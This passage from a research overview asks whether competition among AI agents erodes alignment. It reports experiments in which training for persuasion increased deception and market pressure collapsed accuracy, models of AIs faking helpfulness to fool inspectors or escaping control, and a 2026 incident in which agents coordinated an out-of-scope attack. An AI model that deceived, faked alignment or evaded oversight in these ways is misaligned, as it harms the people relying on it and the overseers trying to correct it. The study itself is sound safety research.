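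He begins with plankton, which remain diverse even though one perfect species might be expected to replace all the others, since they compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. An organism that uses energy on one ability has less for the rest, so species specialise, and each new species creates opportunities for others. Selection can also be frequency-dependent, meaning that a type does worse as it becomes more common. Once one species is everywhere, others gain more by evolving ways to exploit or resist it.

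Competition can also produce cooperation, because a group that works together usually beats individuals who fight one another, but the group needs ways to keep its members honest. Millidge explains several human drives this way. Affection keeps partners together, anger makes people punish cheats, and envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful. Play and curiosity help people discover new things. Cultures later turned such drives into ideas like duty, justice and liberalism, which language models learn from human writing. If competition produced these values once, something similar might evolve among AIs.

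He does not expect this to happen everywhere, and gives conditions that AI might break:

| Condition | Why cooperation needs it | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any member | One AI could become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Both sides benefit from working together | AIs with single, opposed goals would have less to exchange |
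| A risk of cheating | Many human values exist to prevent it | AIs that read one another's thoughts might not need those values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memory would probably help |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | Sharing internal states directly would probably help |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow simple rules such as "do not steal" | AIs might calculate when stealing pays |

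The earlier trading game, in which honest partners earn 3 each, two cheats earn 1 each and a lone cheat earns 5, shows how the conditions interact. If the partner never trusts a cheat again, honesty earns more overall as long as the chance of another deal is above 50%. That threshold rises to about 89% for an agent strong enough to take 20 by cheating. If that agent can also earn 3 per round without a partner, cheating always earns it more. People would be in the weaker partner's position if AIs no longer needed anything from them.

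Cooperation could also become so close that separate agents disappear. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would keep it. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact, so much larger organisations might become stable. Millidge imagines AIs merging into "super-minds", whose values would have to attract the minds that joined. But parts of a super-mind might start reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body. Parts near different stars would also diverge, because signals between them would take years. So selection could continue inside a super-mind or between its separated parts.

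Commenters on the talk questioned whether the values would be worth having. One distinguished caring about a friend from treating someone as a friend because it is useful. People easily abandon useful habits when circumstances change, and the commenter expected a strategic AI to abandon its allies just as readily. Another said that companies have reputations and make agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead.

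In a reply that appears to be his own, Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, but maintained that it can and that it did in human evolution. He also accepted that cooperation among AIs might not include people. Another commenter observed that human kindness evolved among beings of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. This seriously limits the argument, because AIs could have rich and cooperative societies while treating people the way we treat farm animals.

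### What a fully competitive world might contain

Carlsmith considers what would survive if competition favoured "locusts", agents that value growth and power for their own sake. He thinks the word may make this world sound emptier than it would be. Locusts that want to reach other galaxies have to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight clever rivals, so they would probably need great intelligence. He allows that simple replicators might still succeed in some places, as viruses do.

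Consciousness might survive too. An intelligent locust would be conscious if every mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, but nobody knows whether every such mind is. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and he doubts that useful things are always beautiful, giving missiles as an example. Cooperation could survive where it helps the agents involved, though he doubts that it would protect the weak. A world shaped by competition might also be more varied than one covered in paperclips, because its inhabitants would keep adapting to one another.

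A useful trait survives only until a more efficient substitute appears. Suppose play takes up 5% of an agent's time, but the discoveries it leads to raise the agent's output by 8%. Playful agents will outgrow those that never play. If a joyless search procedure then produces the same discoveries in 1% of the time, its users will outgrow the playful agents by about 4% per generation. They would go from one in a thousand to half the population in about 170 generations.

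Variety does not guarantee a good outcome either. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model in biology, pairs of animals compete for food worth 4. Two doves share it and get 2 each, while a hawk takes all 4 from a dove. When two hawks fight, the winner gets the food and the loser suffers an injury worth −10, so they average −3 each. When 40% of the animals are hawks, both types average 1.2 and neither becomes more common. This mixture is stable and diverse, but every animal would do better if there were no hawks, averaging 2 instead of 1.2.

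Some people hope that markets would reward goodness by giving everyone what they want. Carlsmith answers that markets respond to wants backed by money. Unconscious AIs that collected staples and paperclips could trade with each other successfully without making anything good, unless satisfying any preference counts as good. The most optimistic view he mentions is that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a priest and palaeontologist who saw evolution as a movement towards God, but Carlsmith does not share that faith.

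Carlsmith compares a locust world with nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He concludes that a locust world might be acceptable, but is likely enough to be very bad that people should not simply let it happen. The comparison supports his conclusion, since evolution has produced intelligence, cooperation and enormous variety alongside parasites and starvation.

### The power needed to stop it

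The best defence of acceptance is that preventing competition could be worse than allowing it. Sutton thinks people who insist that the whole future must develop their way will end up fighting those who prefer another. He would rely on decentralised cooperation and avoid central control motivated by fear. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. He fears tyranny, and also a world run like an old guild, in which incompetent insiders keep everyone else out and nobody experiments.

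How much risk of tyranny people should accept in order to control competition depends on how bad unlimited competition would be. Suppose the best controlled future is worth 100, a tyranny is worth nothing and unlimited competition is worth 30. Control is the better gamble if its chance of ending in tyranny is below 70%. If competition is worth 80, the chance has to be below 20%. If competition is worth 30 but tyranny is cruel enough to be worth −50, the limit is about 47%. Nobody knows the true values, so anyone confident about either option should also be able to defend their view of the other.

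Attempts to control selection may fail, because selection acts at many levels, from single agents to whole states. But people may need some of the powers that control requires anyway, for example to prevent a small group from using a technology that could destroy everyone. Control can also be partial, as in liberal democracies, which allow markets but restrict certain kinds of competition. When a questioner compared Carlsmith's conclusion to this approach, Carlsmith agreed that he was not departing far from it.

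### What each view would do now

A consistent fatalist would spend nothing on preventing competitive selection, and might use the money to make the present more pleasant. Land's position also requires little beyond removing obstacles to competition, which affects the debate over accelerating AI more than it affects safety research. Adapting to competitive selection would involve many more tasks than either of these positions.

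One option is human enhancement. Millidge recommends better brain–computer interfaces, so that people could take part by exchanging thoughts directly with AIs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2017 that people could either be a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software) or work out how to merge with AI. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* raises the question of who would own the computers that held the merged minds, and expresses doubt that ordinary people would get the chance to merge.

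Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, adds that many people who reject replacement by AI still want transformed versions of themselves to displace biological humans. Enhancement would not end selection either, because enhanced people would still face the pressure Bostrom described to outsource their thinking.

Broad ownership of capital would help people who don't want to alter their minds or bodies. If AI took over most work, people with shares in AI companies would still have an income. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $500,000 per person to give everyone $20,000. The fund would have to start growing while people still earned wages that governments could tax. Shares that people owned themselves would also avoid the dependence on the state that worries Kulveit and colleagues, though only as long as the law protected that ownership.

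Millidge also suggests making as many AIs as possible reasonably aligned, so that they could unite against the few that are not. Their values would not have to be identical, as long as they overlapped in ways that were good for people. He admits that he has no good answers yet, but this advice fits well with present alignment work and is useful even if people keep control.

People who would accept only a worthy successor would fund research on consciousness, moral philosophy and the traits such a successor should have. They would also need to know whether those traits could last. An AI that was wise and kind when it took over might lose those traits under pressure from rivals, or its copies might gradually lose them. A candidate would have to show that it would stay worthy through many generations of competition, and nobody has designed a convincing test for that.

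## What models and experiments show about competition and alignment

Whether an AI's good traits survive many generations of competition depends partly on how fast competition erodes alignment and how fast people can restore it. The case for deferring the problem depends on alignment eroding slowly until aligned AI can help. Others expect it to erode quickly and want to govern AI populations now. Boudry and Friederich expect customers and developers to keep correcting the agents they select. Researchers have recently begun to test these expectations with small experiments and mathematical models.

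### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and discarded the loser. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. This is a single round of selection among messages, but it resembles a market in that whatever wins gets copied.

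El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though they had told the models to be truthful.

The 6.3% gain in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The increases in harm are relative, and most start from a low level. Some of the paired figures also come from different models. The gain in vote share came from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after the second version of the training.

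| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 29% while its engagement improved. Qwen's sales results also fit the theory poorly. In the first version of the training, its misrepresentation rose by 57%, but it won only 50.08% of its contests with the untrained model. Dishonesty and success did not rise together in these two cases, although El and Zou report a strong link between them in eight of ten.

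Real people also compared Llama's sales messages and preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness was real, but it doesn't suggest that people preferred the false claims.

The experiment supports Hendrycks's view that competition can make AI less honest when audiences cannot check what they read. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it, leave a bad review or sue. Repeating the experiment with customers who discover false claims before deciding whether to buy again would show whether ordinary market pressure is enough to prevent deception. If deception still spread, Boudry and Friederich would have much less reason to trust customers to select for honest AI as breeders select for the traits they want.

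A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and also found that training for persuasion alone can produce misaligned behaviour. It reports that safeguards can reduce the problem, which is some evidence that developers can restore alignment lost to competition.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares how each of 12 leading models behaves alone and among competitors, without training any of them to win. This helps to separate selection, in which competition changes which models survive, from any effect that rivals may have on how an unaltered model behaves.

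### Prompts that evolved in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated selection over 25 rounds among 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, every agent tried to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 for each answer, and left the market if they went bankrupt. To replace a bankrupt agent, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

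One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. Another charged agents one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote and did not penalise mistakes. A neutral condition used no money and removed two randomly chosen agents each round. The agents were not told the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not plan how to win.

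| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The unwanted trait in the second market was a collapse in accuracy. The market did not reward wrong answers, but the model needed to write out its working to answer correctly, and that used tokens. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selecting for one changed the other.

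The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest that Claude's rewriting tends to make prompts more careful. If so, the charge for tokens reversed a trend towards accuracy. In Price's equation, the selection term would have been negative and would have outweighed the positive term for changes between parent and offspring. The neutral condition also shows that rewriting alone may have caused the increase in tokens in the first market. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the other three market changes to selection.

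In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition. Selection can therefore remove much of the variety a developer would need to breed a lost trait back into the population.

The results also suggest how much checking would have prevented the collapse. A typical agent from the end of the first market used 283 more tokens per answer than one from the second, but gave 84 fewer wrong answers per hundred. If a market charged one unit per token and fined every mistake, the careful agent would do better once the fine exceeded 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500, buyers would have to catch about two-thirds of the mistakes. Pay would also have to rise, since neither agent could survive on 100 units per answer.

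This experiment shows a harmful trait spreading in 25 rounds although no agent had it as a goal and no rule rewarded it, which supports governing populations as well as aligning single systems. But the outcome followed from payment rules people had chosen, which supports Boudry and Friederich. The second market also assumes that buyers keep paying for wrong answers, which is unlikely for arithmetic but plausible for legal or medical advice that customers cannot judge. Researchers could look for the same effect in real markets by tracking agent quality where buyers can check the work and where they cannot.

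### Helpfulness as insurance

Neither experiment gave helpful agents any special protection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define alignment by what an AI does for people, whatever its goals. They argue that selection might favour alignment because it works like insurance. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable all of them. If people repair helpful systems first, a lineage that helps people will recover from disasters that destroy its rivals.

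Their model works as follows:

1. Each copy either provides a service to people or spends everything on its own replication. The share that helps people is f.
2. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves m successors. A helpful copy leaves m(1 − c), where c is the cost of helping.
3. With probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage. Each copy then leaves h_A successors through the lineage's own ability to restore itself, plus h_H more if people restore it.
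4. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help.

If people help only after shocks, the lineage's long-run growth rate is:

I(f) = p · ln[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) · ln[m(1 − cf)]

As long as people target better than chance, helping them raises the first term and lowers the second. The logarithms are there because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses every copy ends up with nothing, so a lineage can do better by giving up some growth to avoid ruin.

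Selection favours the share of helpful copies that maximises this growth rate:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The first part is the value of the insurance. The second part reduces the result to account for help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake, and the third reduces it to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

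In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, a shock has a 2% chance of occurring in each generation and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources. The formula then gives these shares of helpful copies:

| Accuracy of human targeting | AI cannot restore itself | AI restores itself 10% as well as people do | AI restores itself 20% as well as people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
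| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two thresholds determine whether any alignment survives. Targeting must be more accurate than

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

and the ratio of AI's restoration ability to people's must be lower than

h_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In this case, people need to be right more than 85.5% of the time even if AI cannot restore itself at all. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once AI can restore itself about 20% as well as people can.

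Rewards in normal times are much more powerful. Suppose people give the copies they judge helpful extra resources equal to a fraction B of a self-directed copy's normal output. Full alignment wins if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is the accuracy of people's judgements and c is the cost of alignment. With 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, a bonus of 12.5% is enough, regardless of how rare shocks are or how well AI can restore itself. This supports the view that people can keep selection under control by rewarding good behaviour. But the payments must depend on how much the AI benefits people in general, not just the company that pays.

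The insurance argument also depends heavily on the copies choosing independently, which allows a lineage to be partly helpful. Lo and Zhao examine the opposite assumption, that all copies act alike. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the case above, even with perfect targeting, full alignment loses once AI can restore itself about 0.6% as well as people can. The earlier threshold was 20%. Copies of a model with similar instructions often behave alike, so the lower figure may be closer to reality.

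Records of large failures would help test the model. They could show how often a fault disables a whole lineage, and whether companies first restore the systems that benefit the public or those that earn the most. Lo and Zhao know of no such set of records and treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### How the insurance can lapse

An AI lineage can stop needing human help by putting resources into its own backups and repair systems. In the model, selection switches abruptly from favoring helpfulness to favoring self-repair once self-repair yields more recovery for the same resources. Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of systems, doubling the number of copies halves the help each one gets. In the case above with perfect targeting, if an AI population could restore itself 5% as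 well as people could, it would reach the threshold after growing about fourfold.

People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve their help. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits if AI becomes more helpful, so each person would prefer somebody else to do it. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, those who check and those who help AI systems indiscriminately. If both kinds benefit equally from aligned AI, the extra effort leaves checkers worse off, and they gradually disappear. Checkers can survive if they receive a large enough private benefit and there are enough of them to begin with. In the case above, more than 71% of people would have to be checkers for selection to favour any alignment, even if every checker were perfectly accurate.

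The model is least convincing where it treats checking as a trait that people inherit. People can also change their behaviour by passing laws, and governments already use taxes to pay for public goods such as food inspection. The free-rider problem is more realistic between countries, since each would benefit if another paid to inspect AI, and this supports building international institutions. A good test would be whether countries keep funding AI inspections after others stop.

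In the model, selection can also favour some helpfulness but too little to prevent human decline, because self-directed AI harms people and its influence grows as AI becomes more common. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of plausible values, assuming that AI could not restore itself, and found enough alignment to prevent decline in only 2.4% of them. A 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36.4%. They stress that neither figure is a probability, since the ranges were only illustrative.

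Chance can also affect the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions but different shocks, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of runs. More early shocks sometimes helped people, because they slowed the growth of AI while people were still increasing their capacity to repair it. People are also partly protected if AI depends on them completely for repair. A shrinking human population then weakens AI as well, so AI cannot drive people to extinction in the model.

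### Punishing bad agents, and then stopping

People can also restrict the copying of systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI: self-directed, helpful, self-directed but able to fake helpfulness, and able to escape control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%. Inspectors misjudge 10% of the self-directed and helpful copies, but never catch the fakes. The table gives each type's growth compared with a self-directed copy that faces no penalty.

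| Reduction in copying for systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Helpful systems win only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, selfishness is still an advantage. If it is harsher, it hurts the helpful systems that inspectors punish by mistake so much that systems faking helpfulness overtake them.

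This complicates Müller and colleagues' recommendation to make control as complete as possible. Better inspection may do more good than harsher punishment. If inspectors cut their error rate from 10% to 5%, the upper limit would disappear, and helpful systems would win even if people stopped every copy they judged self-directed. This is another reason to fund tests for deception. But the result assumes that faking stays difficult, and AI systems may become better at it.

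Suppose control works and then ends, perhaps because a government repeals the rules. If people then help AI systems indiscriminately, helpfulness again puts a system at a disadvantage and brings no reward. If the disadvantage is 5% per generation and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, about 7.7%, of its starting value. If helpful systems had outnumbered the others ten to one, they would be in the minority one human generation later.

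Alignment lasts much longer if people keep targeting their help. In three simulated cases, at least 87% of AI activity on average remained helpful during the first human generation after control ended. The helpful share then took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to approach its much lower long-run level. This gives some support to deferral, since a well-aligned start could last long enough for later generations to find a better solution. They would have far less time if agents evolved faster. At one agent generation a day, the quickest case would approach its long-run level in 600 days.

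Researchers could easily test this part of the theory with the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built. They could fine agents for mistakes until accuracy was high, then charge them for tokens instead and count how many rounds accuracy stayed high.

### Agents that police one another

Lo and Zhao rely on people to reward good behaviour. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) supposes that people have lost all control and asks whether AI agents could still keep one another aligned. Each agent has a constitution, a short list of written principles that guides its decisions, and Chassang examines which constitutions can survive selection.

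In his model, some agents grow barley and others grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. They can give beer to people or use it to acquire more farms, so generosity always slows their growth. But agents can read each other's constitutions before trading and refuse to deal with selfish partners.

A rule that only requires agents to share fails because selfish agents grow faster. A second rule could forbid trading with anyone who refuses to share. But agents that keep sharing lose nothing by dropping the second rule, so such agents can accumulate, and selfish agents then find willing partners again. A third rule against trading with agents that lack the second has the same problem, because agents can drop the third without losing anything. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable.

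Suppose each agent shares its beer with people and trades only with agents that have the same restrictions, including this restriction on trade. An agent that weakens its constitution in any way then loses all its trading partners. If agents give half their beer to people, this rule defeats invaders as long as the invaders make up less than a third of the population.

Over a long period, though, repeated mutations may push invaders past that limit. Generous agents then lose quickly, because they refuse most trades and still give away half of their beer. A selfish majority is harder to dislodge than a generous one, so the population eventually spends most of its time in a selfish state. Chassang's formula implies that when mutations are rare, generous agents would dominate about 0.2% of the time, even in a population of only ten.

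His solution is "pragmatic" enforcement, in which agents share and exclude others when they are a large enough majority, and behave selfishly otherwise. Being in the minority therefore does them little harm, and they can recover. Under certain conditions in the simplest version of the model, the population spends at least half its time in a state where every agent is pragmatic and shares with people.

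Chassang then tested four constitutions on 100 farms run by a language model. Each constitution began with an instruction to give people at least half of the beer, although the pragmatic version lowered this to 30% with ungenerous partners. The farms competed for 100 rounds, and he ran each test ten times.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Successful trades |
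|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse agents that do not | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse agents without similar restrictions | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The pragmatic constitution did best, but alignment declined under all four. By the last 20 rounds, farms that started with the first three were giving people only about 6% of their beer. The third constitution, with its strict enforcement, produced a higher rate of sharing than the second, but so many trades failed that people received hardly any more beer.

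These results are a problem for deferral because they count against the idea that a population will stay aligned if every agent starts out aligned. They suggest that rules about who may trade with whom can matter as much as each agent's own values. They also give modest support to Millidge's hope that competing AIs could sustain good behaviour, since agents can keep behaving well for a while even when people have nothing to offer.

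It is less clear how much of the decline came from selection. Each agent's constitution was also its only memory. It held at most ten short principles, and the agents had to use it to record which seeds grew best. In every round, each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch. Practical notes may have crowded out the moral principles even without competition. Running the same experiment with randomly chosen survivors would show how much difference selection made. Chassang also made farms change quickly to save money, so the experiment doesn't predict how fast such a decline would happen in practice.

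The approach relies on agents being able to read one another's real principles. An agent that displayed a generous constitution but ignored it would be like the fakes in Lo and Zhao's model. Letting some agents lie about their constitutions would be a much harder and probably more realistic test.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents acted outside their authorised scope several times in 2026, but this is not in itself evidence of selection, because a flaw in an agent's training or task can cause misbehaviour in a single generation. To show that selection was responsible, investigators would need evidence that misbehaving variants left more successors than others because they misbehaved.

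Chassang thinks the attack on Hugging Face comes close. Agents used a shared message board during the attack to exchange methods and persuade others to join in. One agent passed on a mistaken belief about how its task was scored, and later agents accepted it. There were no reports of agents making full copies of themselves, but Chassang argues that ideas were spreading and evolving among them. The agents also differed, since some refused to take part.

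This is good evidence that AI agents can pass on ideas without sharing weights or code. It is weaker evidence of selection, because a bad idea can spread just because it was posted first. Researchers could check whether the ideas that spread gave agents more computing power or influence than the ideas that did not.

### When AI directs its own evolution

AI that designs its own successors could speed up both the loss of alignment and its repair. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust to a new environment. Under Darwinian evolution, traits stay fixed within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the best lineages spread. Under Lamarckian evolution, agents learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works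 well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution is the slowest.

Aligned AI could use this kind of search to repair its successors, which would strengthen the case for deferral. But the search improves whatever the tests measure. Lo and Zhao find that if the tests have the wrong target, trying more variants only makes the population reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

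They measure the cost of a wrong target by the growth it loses. Suppose one action succeeds in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%, and only copies that choose the successful action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the first action. If a faulty test leads it to settle at 50%, its lost growth per generation is:

0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

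A lineage with the right target would grow about 21% faster per generation, so it could rise from one in a thousand to half the population in about 36 generations. Selection can therefore slowly correct some mistakes, but only those that reduce growth. If a faulty test rewarded profitable deception, selection would reinforce the error, and people would need independent tests to find it.

No experiment has yet measured the rates of erosion and repair in the same population. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell by an average of about 5% per round, which gives a rough idea of the erosion rate. Researchers could add a team that inspected some agents in every round and repaired their prompts, and count the repairs needed to keep accuracy steady. Needing only a few would support the view that people can stay in control. If the team had to repair most of the agents in every round,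 its time would be better spent changing the market's rules.

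## How important, neglected and tractable the work is

Even if such an experiment found that competition erodes alignment quickly and that inspectors can barely keep up, that would not necessarily mean the next researcher should leave alignment to work on selection. The choice would also depend on whether their work on selection would slow the erosion, and whether the same effort would achieve more in alignment.

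### The nearest published assessment

Nobody appears to have ranked long-run selection among AI agents as a problem to work on. The closest assessment is 80,000 Hours' 2025 profile of gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, describes the profile's depth as "exploratory".

80,000 Hours thinks the process could permanently sideline human interests, which might count as an existential catastrophe. But it is very uncertain how likely this is and gives no probability, partly because the problem is hard to separate from power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It is also unsure what would help, and mainly suggests more research by people who know philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science as well as machine learning. It names four organisations where they might do this research, including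 Coefficient Giving, which is 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

80,000 Hours also gives four reasons to think the problem is less pressing. Aligned AI might solve it by default, disempowerment might fall short of a catastrophe, there might be no good solutions, or a future without human control might be nearly as good as other futures. Most of these repeat the earlier disputes over deferral and acceptance, and 80,000 Hours doesn't try to settle them.

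In a newer and broader ranking, 80,000 Hours considers the challenges from advanced AI, taken together, the most pressing in the world (Qureshi 2026, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*). A reader who agrees still has to choose which of those challenges to prioritize.

Gradual disempowerment also overlaps with long-run selection, but the two problems differ enough that an assessment of one is only a rough guide to the other. 80,000 Hours treats Darwinian competition between digital agents as only one of the ways gradual disempowerment could end badly. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, thinks some readers have wrongly reduced the problem to competition. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), he points out that technology can make people self-destructive even when nobody gains a competitive advantage, as some drugs do.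 Ending competition might therefore leave part of the problem in place. Selection could also favour deceptive sales agents long before AI replaces most workers, or locust-like colonisers of space long afterwards.

Estimates of what is at stake depend heavily on values. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He meant a world in which almost everything he values has gone, whether gradually or through a sudden takeover. If he valued flourishing competition in itself, his estimate would fall to 5–10%, even though he would expect the same events, and his main fear would be a stable power that locked in the wrong values.

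### How many people and how much money

Qureshi cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. It covers full-time staff at 115 organisations, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Qureshi thinks the count may be too low because it includes only organisations that call their work AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. But parts of the count may be too high. An employee of one research centre with 25 people in the count thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

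Companies' own safety teams are hard to count. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is an impression based on rough staffing estimates, and it implies far fewer people than Qureshi's figure.

The 2025 count lists just two groups, with 11 staff between them, under multi-agent alignment. The research group that led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment* had five staff, and a group studying lock-in had two. These figures are minimums because the count puts each organisation in only one category, so it misses anyone studying groups of agents inside a larger laboratory. It also leaves out the Cooperative AI Foundation. No one seems to have published a count of people working on selection itself or on post-AGI governance, meaning how to run a society in which AI can do nearly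 all the work.

Funding has grown much faster than staff numbers. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. Both totals include some double counting because a few of the funders fund one another, and neither includes AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

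Very little of this money is clearly for populations of agents. The largest identifiable sum is up to $10 million, about half a percent of the expected total for 2026, from a joint call for research on multi-agent safety. The call's funders include Google DeepMind and the British government's research agency ARIA. Winners will get up to $1 million each over one or two years, but Manifund had seen no winners announced by 1 November. Earlier grants were smaller. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists $500,000 over 2021–2025 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. By comparison, Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation.

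Other funders support relevant work but don't publish how much they spend on it. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million this year. Its interests include cooperation between advanced AI systems, alongside AI misuse, AI welfare and animal welfare. The Transformative AI Fund explicitly covers post-AGI governance, but expects to give only about $4 million in total in 2026.

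An extra person also seems to be worth more now, relative to an extra dollar, than a year ago. Expected funding has more than tripled in a year, while technical staff numbers have grown by about 21% a year. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact.

### Comparing the next unit of work

Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds, and s the chance that the outcome is still good under selection if it does. Then:

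chance of a good outcome = a × s

Raising *a* by Δ*a* gains Δ*a* × *s*, and raising *s* by Δ*s* gains *a* × Δ*s*. Work on selection is therefore the better choice when it raises *s* by a larger proportion than the same effort would raise *a* (Δ*s*/*s* > Δ*a*/*a*).

Every number in the table is illustrative. In each case a is 0.7, and a fixed amount of effort raises either a or s by two percentage points unless otherwise noted in the table. No single researcher could expect to raise either by that much, but only the comparison matters.

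| Assumptions | Gain from alignment work | Gain from selection work |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8 | **1.6 points** | 1.4 points |
| s = 0.4 | 0.8 points | **1.4 points** |
| s = 0.4, but selection work raises s by only one point | **0.8 points** | 0.7 points |
| s = 0.4, with a 50% chance that aligned AI solves selection anyway | **1.4 points** | 0.7 points |
| s = 0.8, and selection work also raises a by half a point | 1.6 points | **1.8 points** |

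If work on either problem would raise its chance of going well by the same number of percentage points, the better choice is the problem less likely to go well. If a is 0.7 and selection work gains only half as many points as alignment work, selection work is the better choice only when s is below 0.35. Duvenaud's estimate leaves a 20–30% chance of avoiding doom, which would imply an s of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 with the same a. For someone who shared his outlook, the choice would be close only if selection work were about half as tractable as alignment work.

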